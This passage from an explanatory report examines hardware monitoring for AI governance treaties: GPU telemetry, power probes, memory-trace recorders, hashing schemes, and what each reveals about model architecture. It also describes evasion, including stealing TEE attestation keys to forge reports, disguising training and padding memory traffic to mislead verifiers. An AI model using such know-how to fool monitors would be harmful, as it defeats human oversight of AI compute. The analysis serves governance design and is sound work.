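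WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap only watched the encrypted data, while Battering RAM redirected memory accesses. The Battering RAM device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. In October, TEE.fail extended WireTap's passive approach to DDR5, the type in newer servers, with equipment that The Hacker News (2025) puts at under $1,000.

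The passive attacks were possible because the processors always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same result. An observer can therefore learn to recognise the value without knowing the key. The accelerator designs that Hua and colleagues considered use version numbers to prevent this.

For remote checks, the most serious result was the theft of attestation keys. A TEE uses such a key to sign a report of which software it is running, so anyone who has the key can sign a false report. TEE.fail, as quoted in The Hacker News, reports that stolen keys also let an attacker run AI workloads on NVIDIA GPUs with no TEE protection. A customer or inspector who relied on the reports would not know that the protection was missing.

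Intel maintains in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that its technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. A customer who trusts the data centre's physical security may accept that position, but it is much harder to accept when the party under inspection owns the data centre. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes extracting keys from the memory bus as relatively easy for a state trying to evade a treaty.

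### Recording traffic before it is hidden

These defences hide traffic from observers outside a trusted boundary, but a governance log could come from a recorder inside it. In SparseLock, for example, the circuits that check for tampering follow the original sequence of tiles, because they act before the chip packs the tiles into bins and after it unpacks them. A recorder at the same point would capture the sequence that the bins are meant to hide. CloakLM gives the serving software an ordinary view of the model's memory, so a log made by that software would not be scrambled.

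An operator therefore cannot rely on these schemes to hide a design from whoever reads such a log. The recorder itself would have to store less, for instance total traffic per minute instead of individual addresses. Even summary readings could still leak secrets. Gloria Z notes that performance counters could help a verifier compare declared work with a chip's actual use, but that CounterSEVeillance, an attack on AMD's TEE, used such counters to extract secrets.

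A recorder outside the boundary would collect the disguised traffic, including any dummy accesses. An operator could add more dummy accesses to make a workload look larger or harder to identify.

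## 2023 to 2026: what AI governance monitoring would record

A verifier wants records of chip activity mainly to find out whether a chip is training a model and whether it is doing the work its operator declared. Since 2023, researchers have proposed records that range from a few readings a second to fingerprints of everything in a chip's memory. The main proposals do not require a complete memory trace like the one Hua and colleagues used.

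### Training and declared use

Rules on AI often apply to training above a certain size. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) gives the example of a US executive order that made developers report training runs of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The order was in effect from October 2023 to January 2025. If 10,000 chips each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would take about 290 days to reach that number. A verifier therefore has to follow thousands of chips for months, but does not need to catch every short job.

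Some proposed agreements would restrict large training runs but not inference, so the verifier has to tell the two apart. Inference needs only a forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and an optimizer update, which applies those changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's task into checking declared work and ruling out undeclared work. To check declared work, the verifier needs evidence that a model and its outputs came from the stated computation, and that the model, data and code meet the rules. To rule out undeclared work, it has to account for all the computing time in known data centres and look for hidden ones. Chip records can help with all of this except finding hidden data centres.

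Within one country, a cloud provider could keep the records and check its own customers. Rival states may have no intermediary they all trust, so many international proposals try to limit what the verifier sees.

### Fingerprints of a chip's memory

Much of this work starts from Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe an audit based on it in *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. At random times, the chip takes a snapshot of its memory and calculates a short code called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, any change to the data gives a different one, and nobody can work out the data from the hash. The chip keeps the hashes in secure hardware. At an audit, the developer hands over full snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and input data needed to explain how the memory changed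 between snapshots.

The chip itself would need very little storage. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, while a common type of hash takes up 32 bytes. One snapshot an hour would produce 8,760 hashes a year, or about 280 kB. The developer would have to keep the full snapshots, about 700 TB per chip each year, or be able to recreate them.

A snapshot contains the values in memory at one moment, including the weights, but it doesn't show the order in which the chip read them, as a memory trace does. The hashes alone reveal almost nothing about the model. An auditor who receives a snapshot has the weights, and Petrie and Aarne consider detailed audits suitable only where the developer accepts sharing that much.

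The verifier also has to know what each part of the memory contains. In the on-chip version of Baker and colleagues' scheme, system software with access to the kernels and the memory would verify the operator's code and the locations of the model and data. Baker and colleagues list this software as an open problem. An attacker has to infer from a memory trace which region holds the weights, whereas a verifier would test the operator's declaration. Weights should stay the same during inference but change with every update during training, so if a chip hashed the weight region twice during declared inference and got two different results, the verifier would have a reason to investigate.

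*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) raises the further possibility of keeping compute graphs in secure memory on the chip. A compute graph lists the operations in a computation and how data pass between them, so it would directly record much of the architecture.

### A recorder beneath the memory

The proposals that most resemble the attacks on memory traffic would put a recorder inside the memory itself. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* (2025) proposes placing a small open-source chip, or chiplet, beneath an accelerator's HBM stacks. It would observe memory traffic directly, without depending on accurate reports from the main processor. The same design could work with several companies' accelerators because they share the HBM standard. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) also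 credits the idea of monitoring HBM traffic from a chiplet to *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues.

Seeing all the traffic does not mean storing it. Petrie lists several kinds of evidence that the chiplet could vouch for:

- snapshots of memory
- the instructions sent to the GPU
- the results of random checks, in which the chiplet verifies a small part of the claimed computation or a few data transfers

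These checks would need only a modest processor. A Blackwell GPU has 192 main computing units, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that repeating one unit's work would take about 0.5% of the GPU's computing power.

Storing a record of every memory access would be impractical. An H100 moves about 3 TB a second between its processor and its HBM. If each access carries 64 bytes, that is about 47 billion accesses a second. Using eight bytes to record each access's address, time and type (read or write) would produce 375 GB of logs a second, or 32 PB a day, for a single GPU.

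Current HBM has little or no programmable computing ability, although manufacturers are trying to add it. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider other places for the recorder. A network card can read a GPU's memory directly, and a device in a spare PCIe slot might be able to as well, but NVIDIA's confidential computing mode currently blocks other companies' devices from doing this. NVIDIA's GPUs also reportedly contain 10 to 40 small control processors, some of which can reach the memory controllers. With NVIDIA's help, a firmware update might turn one of these processors into a recorder.

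Wherever the recorder is, it could check compliance itself and release only a signed certificate. The verifier would then see the result but not the measurements used to reach it.

### Nine readings a second

Once a second, Rahman and Tajdari collected nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already report through NVML: processor use, memory use as a percentage, memory occupied, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Collecting them does not measurably slow the GPU. By contrast, they report that a monitoring system that uses an NVIDIA profiler to read 24 counters for each kernel makes the work take 13 to 54 times as long.

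The study recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200, a data-centre GPU. The runs included training, inference, and unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier used 30 seconds of readings at a time to predict whether the GPU was training, and was right 98.2% of the time.

Rahman and Tajdari describe this figure in one place as covering the whole collection and in another as a baseline that excludes disguised training. It comes from 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must include nearly all of the 421 runs in which they disguised training.

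The classifier raised false alarms in about 3% of the windows without training. At that rate, in a data centre with 10,000 GPUs all doing inference, it would flag around 300 GPUs in any half-minute. The verifier could wait to see which alarms persisted. It could also require stronger evidence before each alarm, at the risk of missing more training.

When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was above 99% every time. Accuracy on data-centre GPUs was often below 50% when they trained it on a single consumer model.

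A cloud provider could use these readings to check on its customers, because it controls the machines that report them. An outside regulator could not rely on readings from a data centre's owner, who could alter them in software. Rahman and Tajdari say the regulator would need a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, a key in the hardware to sign the readings, and proof that nobody has changed the monitoring software.

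### A probe on the power supply

An external sensor avoids the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp tested their current probe on an H200 as a tool an auditor would own. The probe took 10 million samples a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering their 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI workload. Their classifier first separated AI work from non-AI work, then training from inference. It was 97% accurate on models not in its training data.

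The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training, appearing in the recording as a brief dip. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory bandwidth to limit the speed of this step, which makes it electrically quieter than the forward and backward passes.

The probe sampled faster than necessary. Most of the AI signal was below about 20 kHz, so keeping only one sample in 256 had little effect on accuracy. That leaves about 39,000 samples a second, which is enough for frequencies up to about 19.5 kHz because a recording needs at least two samples per cycle.

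*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe to check declared use. It recorded the supply current of one H200 at about 200,000 samples a second while the GPU read prompts, generated tokens or sat idle. A model fitted only to this declared work flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of training runs. On the test day it detected all 188 scored periods of undeclared training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

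The reference recordings must include everything the operator is allowed to do. When they included only token generation, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. The language model in these tests had only 168 million weights, so the recordings may not resemble those from a large commercial service.

Detection rates stayed high for most of the disguises these researchers tried, but were much lower for a few that were not in the classifiers' training data.

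An auditor's probe needs physical access to the hardware, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously. Their tests and Kimpson's each used a single GPU, so these tests do not show how well the method would work across a data centre.

### How telemetry, external sensing and memory traces differ

The table compares these readings with a complete memory trace of an H100, assuming four bytes per telemetry reading, two per probe sample and eight per memory access.

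| | GPU telemetry | Current probe | Complete memory trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of recording | Inside the GPU | On the power supply | In or beside the memory |
| Measurements per second | 9 | 10 million | About 47 billion |
| Data per GPU per day | 3 MB | 1.7 TB | 32 PB |
| Contents | Readings for the whole GPU | Changes in total current | Address, time and type of every access |

Telemetry and current measurements both combine everything the GPU is doing into a few numbers. The probe tracks changes in activity at a much finer time resolution, but it measures only one quantity, while NVML also reports how much memory is in use and how much data crosses the PCIe link. A memory trace records each access separately, which allowed Hua and colleagues to measure each layer.

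### Timing a test task

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that sends the GPU a task, checks the answer and measures how long it took. The verifier does not record the customer's work, but a GPU that is busy with other work should answer more slowly.

The tasks test different parts of the GPU. One is a search for a number whose hash meets a target, which many parts of the chip can work on at once. Another is a chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result. The verifier can also send large matrix multiplications, or time how quickly the GPU reads data to test whether the data are in its own memory.

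The verifier sets a minimum rate λ, in rounds per second, and accepts the result if

average time per round ≤ 1 / λ

If λ is 0.5, the average must be no more than two seconds. Rounds of 1.8, 1.9 and 2.6 seconds average 2.1, so the GPU fails the test. The verifier would conclude that the GPU was not giving the tasks the agreed share of its capacity, but would not know what else the GPU was doing.

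Monfared and colleagues designed this for cases where the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor its host computer. The log contains only the verifier's own tasks and the response times. But the tasks use power and computing time that the operator could otherwise sell.

### Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

Cankaya and colleagues would place the recorder at the edge of the data centre instead of on each chip. Their device would hash all data entering and leaving and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator would keep the original data. The verifier and the operator could both note when each hash arrived.

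Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes. The operator sends the corresponding prompts and answers to a closed facility, which repeats the computation and checks whether the output produces the same hash. The verifier does not see the prompts or answers directly. Cankaya and colleagues leave the design of the facility to other work and point to a 2026 report by Tlaie Boria on facilities where the operator repeats computations under controlled conditions.

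Each hash can cover a group of network packets. Suppose a group has 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the model sends an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. To reproduce that hash, the operator has to supply both prompts.

The verifier does not need to check every hash. If a fraction p of the records is false, the probability that k random checks find at least one false record is

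1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 0.1%, 3,200 checks would find one about 96% of the time.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens a second. In the least efficient case, with a separate hash for every token, the verifier would store 200 PB of hashes a year and the operator 1,260 PB of original data. Hard drives for the original data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. A complete memory trace of one H100 would fill those drives in less than six weeks.

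Hashing tokens one at a time would also fail to keep them secret. A language model's vocabulary has around 200,000 tokens, so the verifier could hash all of them in advance, each in its standard wrapper, and look up the matches. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens in each message or hashing about 100 packets together, which leaves too many possible texts to try.

This system is mainly meant to stop the results of an undeclared computation from leaving the data centre unnoticed. It would not directly detect the computation itself. Repeating enough of the declared work could also show that the GPUs had little time for anything else. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar calculation using power meters to estimate a data centre's total computing. If the estimate came to 100 units and the declared work accounted for 92, the operator would have to explain the other eight.

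The closed facility can confirm a hash only if it reproduces the output exactly. Small differences in the order of arithmetic can change a language model's answer, so the operator might have to log which kernels it used, how it grouped requests, how it divided the model among GPUs and which random numbers it used to choose tokens. The facility would need these records, but the verifier would not receive them directly.

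### Which mechanisms exist

The table lists the main designs and studies. Where the status is "proposal", the mechanism exists only as a design.

| Work | What it records | How often | Where | Who reads it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Hashes of memory | At random times | On the chip | Auditor | Proposal |
| Petrie | Memory snapshots, instructions or random checks | Selected samples | Beneath the HBM | Verifier, as signed statements | Proposal |
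| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine NVML readings | Once a second | In the GPU | Cloud provider or regulator | Readings exist, but without protection from tampering |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current | 10 million times a second | Power supply | Auditor | Tested on one GPU |
| Kimpson | Supply current | About 200,000 times a second | Power supply | Verifier | Tested on one GPU |
| Monfared and colleagues | Response times for test tasks | At intervals | Verifier's computer | Verifier | Experimental |
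| Cankaya and colleagues | Hashes of data entering and leaving | Continuously | Edge of the data centre | Verifier reads hashes, closed facility checks the data | Proposal |

Cankaya and colleagues say most of the parts for their device are already on sale. Stock exchanges, for example, use similar network equipment to record and timestamp trades. The researchers expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers several months.

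Software that signs records of AI work is also at an early stage. Petrie and Aarne describe projects by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that use trusted execution environments. In EQTY Lab's version, keys in the processor and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and another key signs the code and data loaded later for training. An auditor given the detailed logs can check the signatures, but physical attacks on these environments can undermine that evidence.

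New hardware would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build a recorder into all the leading accelerator designs, and that older chips without one would stay useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Because this adds up to 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work, Petrie and Aarne also look for recorders that operators could add to existing chips.

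## What a governance log would reveal at each level of detail

No published study appears to have worked out the design of an unfamiliar model from an ordinary governance log, but the attack research allows an estimate. One way to make it is to choose a model, calculate the memory traffic it would cause, and check which of its dimensions a reader could recover from the log. The results are inferences from arithmetic and from attacks on other systems, and a real log would be less tidy.

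### A model with 70 billion weights

Suppose an operator runs a dense transformer with 70 billion weights of one byte each. It has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a feed-forward width of 28,672, the same as Meta's published Llama models of this size. One GPU holds the whole model and generates 30 tokens a second for one user.

Unlike classic transformer layers, these layers have key and value matrices that are narrower than the query matrix, and three feed-forward matrices instead of two. In the table, a MiB is 1,048,576 bytes.

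| Matrices in each layer | Dimensions | Size of each |
|---|---|---|
| Query and attention output | 8,192 × 8,192 | 64 MiB |
| Key and value | 8,192 × 1,024 | 8 MiB |
| Three feed-forward matrices | 8,192 × 28,672 | 224 MiB |

The seven matrices in each layer total 816 MiB, so the 80 layers total 68.5 GB. A final matrix, used to score 128,256 possible tokens, adds about 1 GB. The GPU therefore reads just under 70 GB of weights for every token.

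### Total bytes read per second

At 30 tokens a second, the GPU reads about 2.1 TB a second. A reader who has this figure and the token rate can divide:

2.1 TB / 30 = 70 GB = parameters × bytes per parameter

Weight traffic totaling 70 GB is equally consistent with 70 billion parameters at one byte each, 35 billion at two bytes, and 140 billion at half a byte. The total also doesn't show how the operator's model divides its weights into layers, since 80 layers would produce the same traffic as 40 layers of twice the size.

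The token rate has to come from another source. If the reader assumed 60 tokens a second, the estimate would fall to 35 GB. Billing records could supply the rate, and so could a record of outgoing data like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose. Their gateway would also remove timing signals from the data to stop an operator from smuggling information out, but it should still be possible to count tokens per minute.

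Batching causes a larger error. If the GPU serves 32 users together, it reads the weights once per step and produces 32 tokens. Someone who divided 2.1 TB by 960 tokens, instead of by the number of steps, would wrongly conclude that the model was only 2.2 GB.

The cache of keys and values also adds traffic. In this model, the cache holds 2,048 numbers in each of the 80 layers for every earlier token, or 163,840 bytes per token at one byte per number. After 10,000 tokens, that adds 1.64 GB per step for one user. For 32 users with conversations of that length, it adds 52 GB, which would make the model look almost 75% larger than it is.

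A long log gets around this problem because the cache grows with the text while the weights stay the same size. Suppose one user's traffic is 71.64 GB per step after 10,000 tokens and 73.28 GB after 20,000. Each block of 10,000 tokens adds 1.64 GB, so traffic with no earlier text would be 70 GB per step. The growth rate also gives the number of layers multiplied by the combined width of the keys and values.

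Fusing kernels barely changes the total memory read per token, since the GPU still has to read every weight. Splitting the model across eight GPUs leaves about 8.7 GB per token on each, and someone reading the log would have to know which eight GPUs' figures to add together. For a mixture-of-experts model, the total covers only the experts in use.

Current NVML readings don't include the number of bytes read from or written to memory. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine readings, including memory utilisation, which NVIDIA defines as the percentage of time the GPU spent reading or writing memory. A GPU reading 1 TB a second continuously and another reading 2.1 TB a second could both show 100%. NVML's figure for memory occupied is more useful, because the weights can't take up more than that. However, serving programs often reserve most of the GPU's memory for the cache of keys and values, so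 the figure may be close to the GPU's capacity whatever the model's size.

A log that covered model loading could reveal more. If the host sent the model over the PCIe link at 2 GB a second, the log would contain 35 readings of about 2,000 MB per second, which add up to 70 GB. The sum would be approximate because each reading is an average over only 20 milliseconds.

Average rates are also weak evidence on the verifier's main question. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 ways of running models on an H100 without training them and compared the arithmetic per byte of memory traffic. The ratio fell within the range for training in 101 cases. They concluded that a monitor needs to track how activity changes over time.

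### Fast samples without addresses

The example model runs 80 × 30 = 2,400 layers a second. A recorder would need more than two samples per layer, or over 4,800 a second, to show individual layers. A reading once a second averages 2,400 layers. Polling NVML more often would not help much, because according to Gargiulo and Kulp its readings update only tens of times a second. At 50 updates a second, each reading would still cover 48 layers.

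In a fast enough recording, a reader could look for two rhythms, one for each token and one for each layer. Their ratio gives the number of layers:

2,400 / 30 = 80

The layer count and the byte count together give an approximate width. Each layer would have about 70 GB / 80 = 0.875 GB of weights. A reader who assumed one byte per weight and the classic layout, with 12d² weights per layer, would calculate a width of about 8,540, which is about 4% more than the real width of 8,192.

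Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe is fast enough. It takes about 4,200 samples during each of the example's layers, and the layers repeat 2,400 times a second, well inside the range where they found most of the signal from AI work. The probe does not respond to changes slower than 34 times a second, so it would miss the basic rhythm of 30 tokens a second. But a repeating pattern usually also produces signals at multiples of its rate, here 60 and 90 times a second, which the probe could pick up.

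It isn't clear whether the layers would be visible. Alhalawani and colleagues could count them on a Raspberry Pi, but a data-centre GPU has power circuits that smooth its current, and its kernels run for much less time. Gargiulo and Kulp classified workloads and didn't look for layers.

A fast counter of memory traffic would avoid the smoothing, but it would face a difficulty that the attacks on convolutional networks did not. When a language model generates text for one user, the GPU spends nearly all its time reading weights, so the traffic stays close to its maximum from one matrix to the next. The useful information is in the short pauses between kernels. At 2.1 TB a second, a 64 MiB matrix takes 32 microseconds to read and a 224 MiB matrix takes 112. With a million samples a second, a reader could measure both times and learn that the feed-forward matrices are 3.5 times as large. Real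 kernels don't all read at the same speed, so the measured ratio would be rougher.

The usual complications affect this kind of log in different ways.

- **Batching** makes the length of a step vary as users come and go. The reader would have to count layers within single steps, because the rhythm would drift over a longer recording.
- **Cached text** lengthens the attention part of every layer. With 32 conversations of 10,000 tokens, reading the cache would add about 0.3 milliseconds to a layer that otherwise takes 0.4.
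- **Fusion** removes pauses inside a layer, but the layers still repeat.
- **Splitting** matters most. If each of eight GPUs holds ten layers, someone watching one GPU counts ten. If each GPU holds an eighth of every matrix, it still runs all 80 layers, and the pauses in which the GPUs exchange results could make the layers easier to count.

### Addresses and sizes

A log that listed each region the GPU read, with its size, would give most of the design directly. In the example, the reader finds blocks of 64 MiB and 224 MiB in every layer. The attention output matrix is usually square, so with one byte per weight the width is

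√67,108,864 = 8,192

and the feed-forward width is 234,881,024 / 8,192 = 28,672. The final matrix, divided by the width in the same way, gives the vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

Unlike the byte total, the block sizes also help to determine the number of bytes per weight. At two bytes, the 64 MiB block would hold 33,554,432 weights, which cannot form a square attention matrix. At four bytes, the widths would be 4,096 and 14,336, which is possible, but few operators would use four bytes per weight to serve a language model. Like the whole-number equations for convolutional layers, this reasoning relies on convention, and it could mislead the reader if the designer chose an attention matrix that was not square.

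Even this log would not reveal all of the design. A model with 64 attention heads of 128 numbers has matrices of the same size as one with 32 heads of 256, so matrix sizes alone would not distinguish them. The log would not show the values of the weights either.

Batching doesn't change where the weights are stored, so it hardly affects these measurements. The key-value cache occupies a region of memory that grows, which distinguishes it from the weights.

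Serving programs often fuse the query, key and value matrices into one block of 80 MiB and two of the feed-forward matrices into one of 448 MiB. The attention output matrix and the last feed-forward matrix stay separate, at 64 and 224 MiB, so the reader can still calculate both widths. Subtracting the attention output matrix's 64 MiB from the 80 MiB block leaves 16 MiB for the key and value matrices.

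If eight GPUs each hold an eighth of every matrix, the blocks shrink to 8 MiB and 28 MiB, but their ratio is still 3.5. A reader who did not know about the split would find that the smaller block's size, 8,388,608 bytes, is not a perfect square, which would at least suggest that something was missing.

The processor's cache hides less of a transformer than of the networks that Hua and colleagues studied. The weights are too large to fit in the cache, so they would appear in the log. While the model writes an answer for one user, the numbers that pass between layers take up about 16 kB at two bytes each, so they probably never reach the memory bus. During an 8,000-token prompt, they take up 131 MB, more than the 50 MB cache of an H100, so some of them would also appear in the log. A reader who knew the prompt's length could then calculate the model's width without assuming that any matrix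 was square.

A log at this level could also expose users' text if the model has experts and the log separates one token from the next.

### The closest tests so far

Storing every access is impractical, but a recorder could keep a summary for each region of memory. The research note *Reverse engineering the memory layout of GPU inference* describes an experiment with this approach, intended for monitoring AI agreements. The researchers wanted a monitor to find a model's weights, cached text and output scores in memory without knowing the architecture.

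Because NVIDIA's standard profiling interface gave only totals without addresses, the researchers modified each kernel to record its own accesses as it ran. Exact counts of 60 properties for every 4 kB page of an 80 GB memory would have taken about 10 GB, so they kept approximate counts in a structure called a count-min sketch.

A count-min sketch has several short rows of counters, and a formula assigns each page to one counter in every row. Pages sometimes share a counter, which can only make its value too high, so the best estimate for a page is its lowest counter value. If a page's counters read 12, 9 and 15, the estimate is 9.

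The researchers ran about 1,000 inference jobs with different architectures, sizes and settings, and trained a small network to label each page. On new jobs it labelled 95% of pages correctly, compared with about 33% for always choosing the most common label.

The note doesn't report any attempt to calculate a model's dimensions. Still, a 64 MiB matrix covers 16,384 pages, and if the count were 5% too high or too low, the calculated width would be between about 7,985 and 8,394. The only multiple of 256 in that range is 8,192, so even a summary this rough might be enough to identify the width of a model with conventional dimensions. However, an operator would have to accept modified kernels, which is much more intrusive than logging readings the GPU already produces.

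*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing an architecture from measurements, with a system that checks claims about a model's size. A customer who pays for a large model might want to know that the cloud provider isn't serving a smaller one, and a regulator might want to enforce a maximum size. The system reads performance counters for every kernel. Because the amount of arithmetic depends on the width and number of layers, the system can search for a model that fits the counters but contradicts the claim.

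The tests in the published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, show how this works. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights. If the claimed minimum is 6 billion, the search should find no model below 6 billion that fits. If the claimed minimum is 10 billion, the search should find one below 10 billion, and the claim is false. The code also compares the bytes the GPU loaded for the query, key and value matrices with the theoretical number, the same calculation as for the 80 MiB block in the example.

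An operator might try to hide a large model by splitting its matrices so that each multiplication is smaller. The tests include 14 configurations that address this, all for layers with a width of 1,024 and a feed-forward width of 4,096. One leaves every matrix whole, three split all of them, and ten split between one and five of them at random.

Rahman and Tajdari say *Wave* identifies families of inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy. They add that its profiler slows the GPU too much for continuous use, although a verifier could run it for a few tokens at a time.

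A limit on a model's size does not specify its architecture, and per-kernel counters are much more detailed than the readings in most governance proposals. Gargiulo and Kulp have released all 1,610 of their supply-current recordings, which cover 17 models with public designs, so anyone could now test directly whether the number of layers can be recovered from them.

The table sets out what each kind of log would probably reveal about the example model.

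| Log | What a reader could work out | What else they would need | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVML, once a second | How much the GPU is in use, an upper limit on size, perhaps the size during loading | Whether software reserves memory in advance | Attacks that chose between known models |
| Total bytes read per second | 70 GB of weights | Steps per second, bytes per weight | Calculation only |
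| Fast samples without addresses | 80 layers, approximate width | Byte count, how the operator split the model | Layers visible on a Raspberry Pi, attacks on consumer GPUs |
| Counters for each kernel | Limits on size, probably the main dimensions | The general type of model | *Wave* |
| Addresses and sizes | 80 layers, both widths, vocabulary | How the operator split the model | Labelled memory pages, attacks on small image networks |

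### How a verifier's position differs from an attacker's

A verifier would usually have better data than the researchers who carried out the attacks. Cache attacks miss some function calls, and antennas pick up Wi-Fi signals. A recorder inside the machine avoids both problems and could run for months, while many of the attacks recorded for only seconds or minutes. The example model runs 207 million layers a day. Averaging one measurement from each would reduce random noise by a factor of about 14,000, if the layers were identical and the log's reader could align the measurements.

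Averaging over a longer log does not correct a mistaken assumption. For example, if a reader assumes that each weight takes two bytes when it takes one, the estimate will be off by a factor of two whether the log covers a day or a year.

The verifier can also prepare better than an attacker, who has to buy a similar GPU and guess which software the victim uses. A verifier could own the same chips and require the operator to run known models for calibration. If the operator has declared a design, the verifier only has to test one prediction, about 70 GB of traffic per step in the example, instead of searching through every model that could produce the traffic.

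Many of the high accuracy figures in the attack papers don't apply to this task, because the classifiers chose from fixed lists that would not include a company's newest model. The calculations for the example need no list, but nobody has tested them on a busy commercial service.

An operator who knows about the log can also change the traffic, whereas victims in the attack papers mostly ran their networks normally. The operator could easily make a model look larger. Adding 30 GB of useless reads to every step would make the model appear to have 100 GB of weights, but would slow it from 30 tokens a second to 21.

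Making a model look smaller is harder. A dense model uses every weight in every step, so the GPUs cannot read much less than its full size per step. The operator would have to hide some of the GPUs or overstate the number of steps. A byte count therefore works better for enforcing a maximum size than a minimum, as long as the verifier has an independent count of steps and a complete list of chips.

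Someone who stole the log would have the same clean measurements as the verifier. They might lack the calibration runs and the operator's declaration, but could replace much of that by renting the same type of GPU.

### Does telemetry preserve privacy if it contains no content?

Rahman and Tajdari call their NVML readings content-agnostic and privacy-preserving. They argue that power, temperature and utilisation are physical effects, and that collecting them gives no access to weights, training data, hyperparameters or application logic. Monitoring that requires access to proprietary information would face legal, operational and ethical objections. If a classifier can tell from these readings alone whether a GPU is training, a regulator does not need that access.

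The argument is mostly sound for architecture. One reading per second cannot show the layers, and without a byte count a reader would struggle to work out even the size of the example model. The readings also reveal far less than the memory snapshots that some other proposals would give an auditor.

But someone without access to information may still be able to infer it. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier learned to recognise the communication patterns of training that splits the weights across several GPUs. They also calculate the length of each pass through the training data from the rhythm of the power readings. Both are details of how a developer trains. Attackers have used NVML readings to tell known models apart, and Fu and colleagues predicted a user's age from a whole GPU's power draw.

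*TranScope* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It measured how a processor's hardware counters changed when a model handled familiar or unfamiliar input. All inputs had the same length and size, so the model did the same amount of work on each. For a language model with 110 million weights, the researchers compared structured and random text by counting clock cycles and the processor's look-ups of memory addresses. They attribute any differences to how the model reacted to the input. If such differences are reliable, counters that contain no content could still hint at what a model saw in training.

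The researchers listed counters with an effect size above 0.2, measured as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the measurements. At exactly 0.2, someone guessing from one input would be right about 54% of the time. With the average of 100 independent inputs, they would be right about 84% of the time, so a long log could make a weak signal useful. The listed counters covered single runs of a model with 4.4 million weights on Haswell, an Intel processor design from 2013. NVML readings once a second would blur such differences much more.

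People who want this kind of data for other purposes also treat it as sensitive. *Privacy-Preserving Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs* (2025) proposes that chip designers collect performance counters from customers' GPUs to improve future products, provided that the customers' applications are protected. It criticises existing tools for giving users no private way to share the data.

The claim is therefore too broad, but the monitoring studies suggest how to make it more accurate. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier separates training from inference using only patterns over time. It ignores the absolute levels of memory, power and clock speed, which are among the most informative readings about a model's size. Gargiulo and Kulp's features do not depend on signal strength either.

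A recorder could calculate the patterns on site, pass on the result and delete the readings. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was 98.15% accurate with only five seconds of data, so the recorder would not need to keep much. It would still need the absolute levels briefly, because the step that separates AI from other work depends heavily on them. But once the readings were deleted, nobody could check what had caused an alarm if the operator disputed it.

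### What a secret architecture is worth

The harm from a leak depends on what the reader did not already know. A log of the example model would reveal almost nothing new about its design, because Meta has published it. Many operators run open models, whose dimensions are already public. A log might still show which model a company had chosen, which some companies would prefer to keep private.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that outsiders can also learn some of a secret model's dimensions through ordinary use of a company's programming interface, without any access to the hardware. Carlini and colleagues found that OpenAI's ada and babbage models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and for under $20 they extracted the models' entire final matrix, apart from some mathematical ambiguity. They also recovered the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo. Competitors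 would therefore learn less that is new from a governance log than they would if companies gave outsiders no access to their models.

For an unpublished model, the total size is probably the most valuable number, because a competitor can use it to estimate costs. If a model reads 70 GB per step on a GPU with 3,350 GB a second of bandwidth, the GPU can perform at most 48 steps a second. Someone who also knew the usual batch size and the GPU's rental price could work out roughly what each token costs and how much profit the company makes on it.

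Details such as the number of experts or an unusual arrangement of layers can come from expensive experiments, and a competitor who saw them in a log could skip some of that work. A log might also show that a rival was using a new type of layer, but not how the layer worked.

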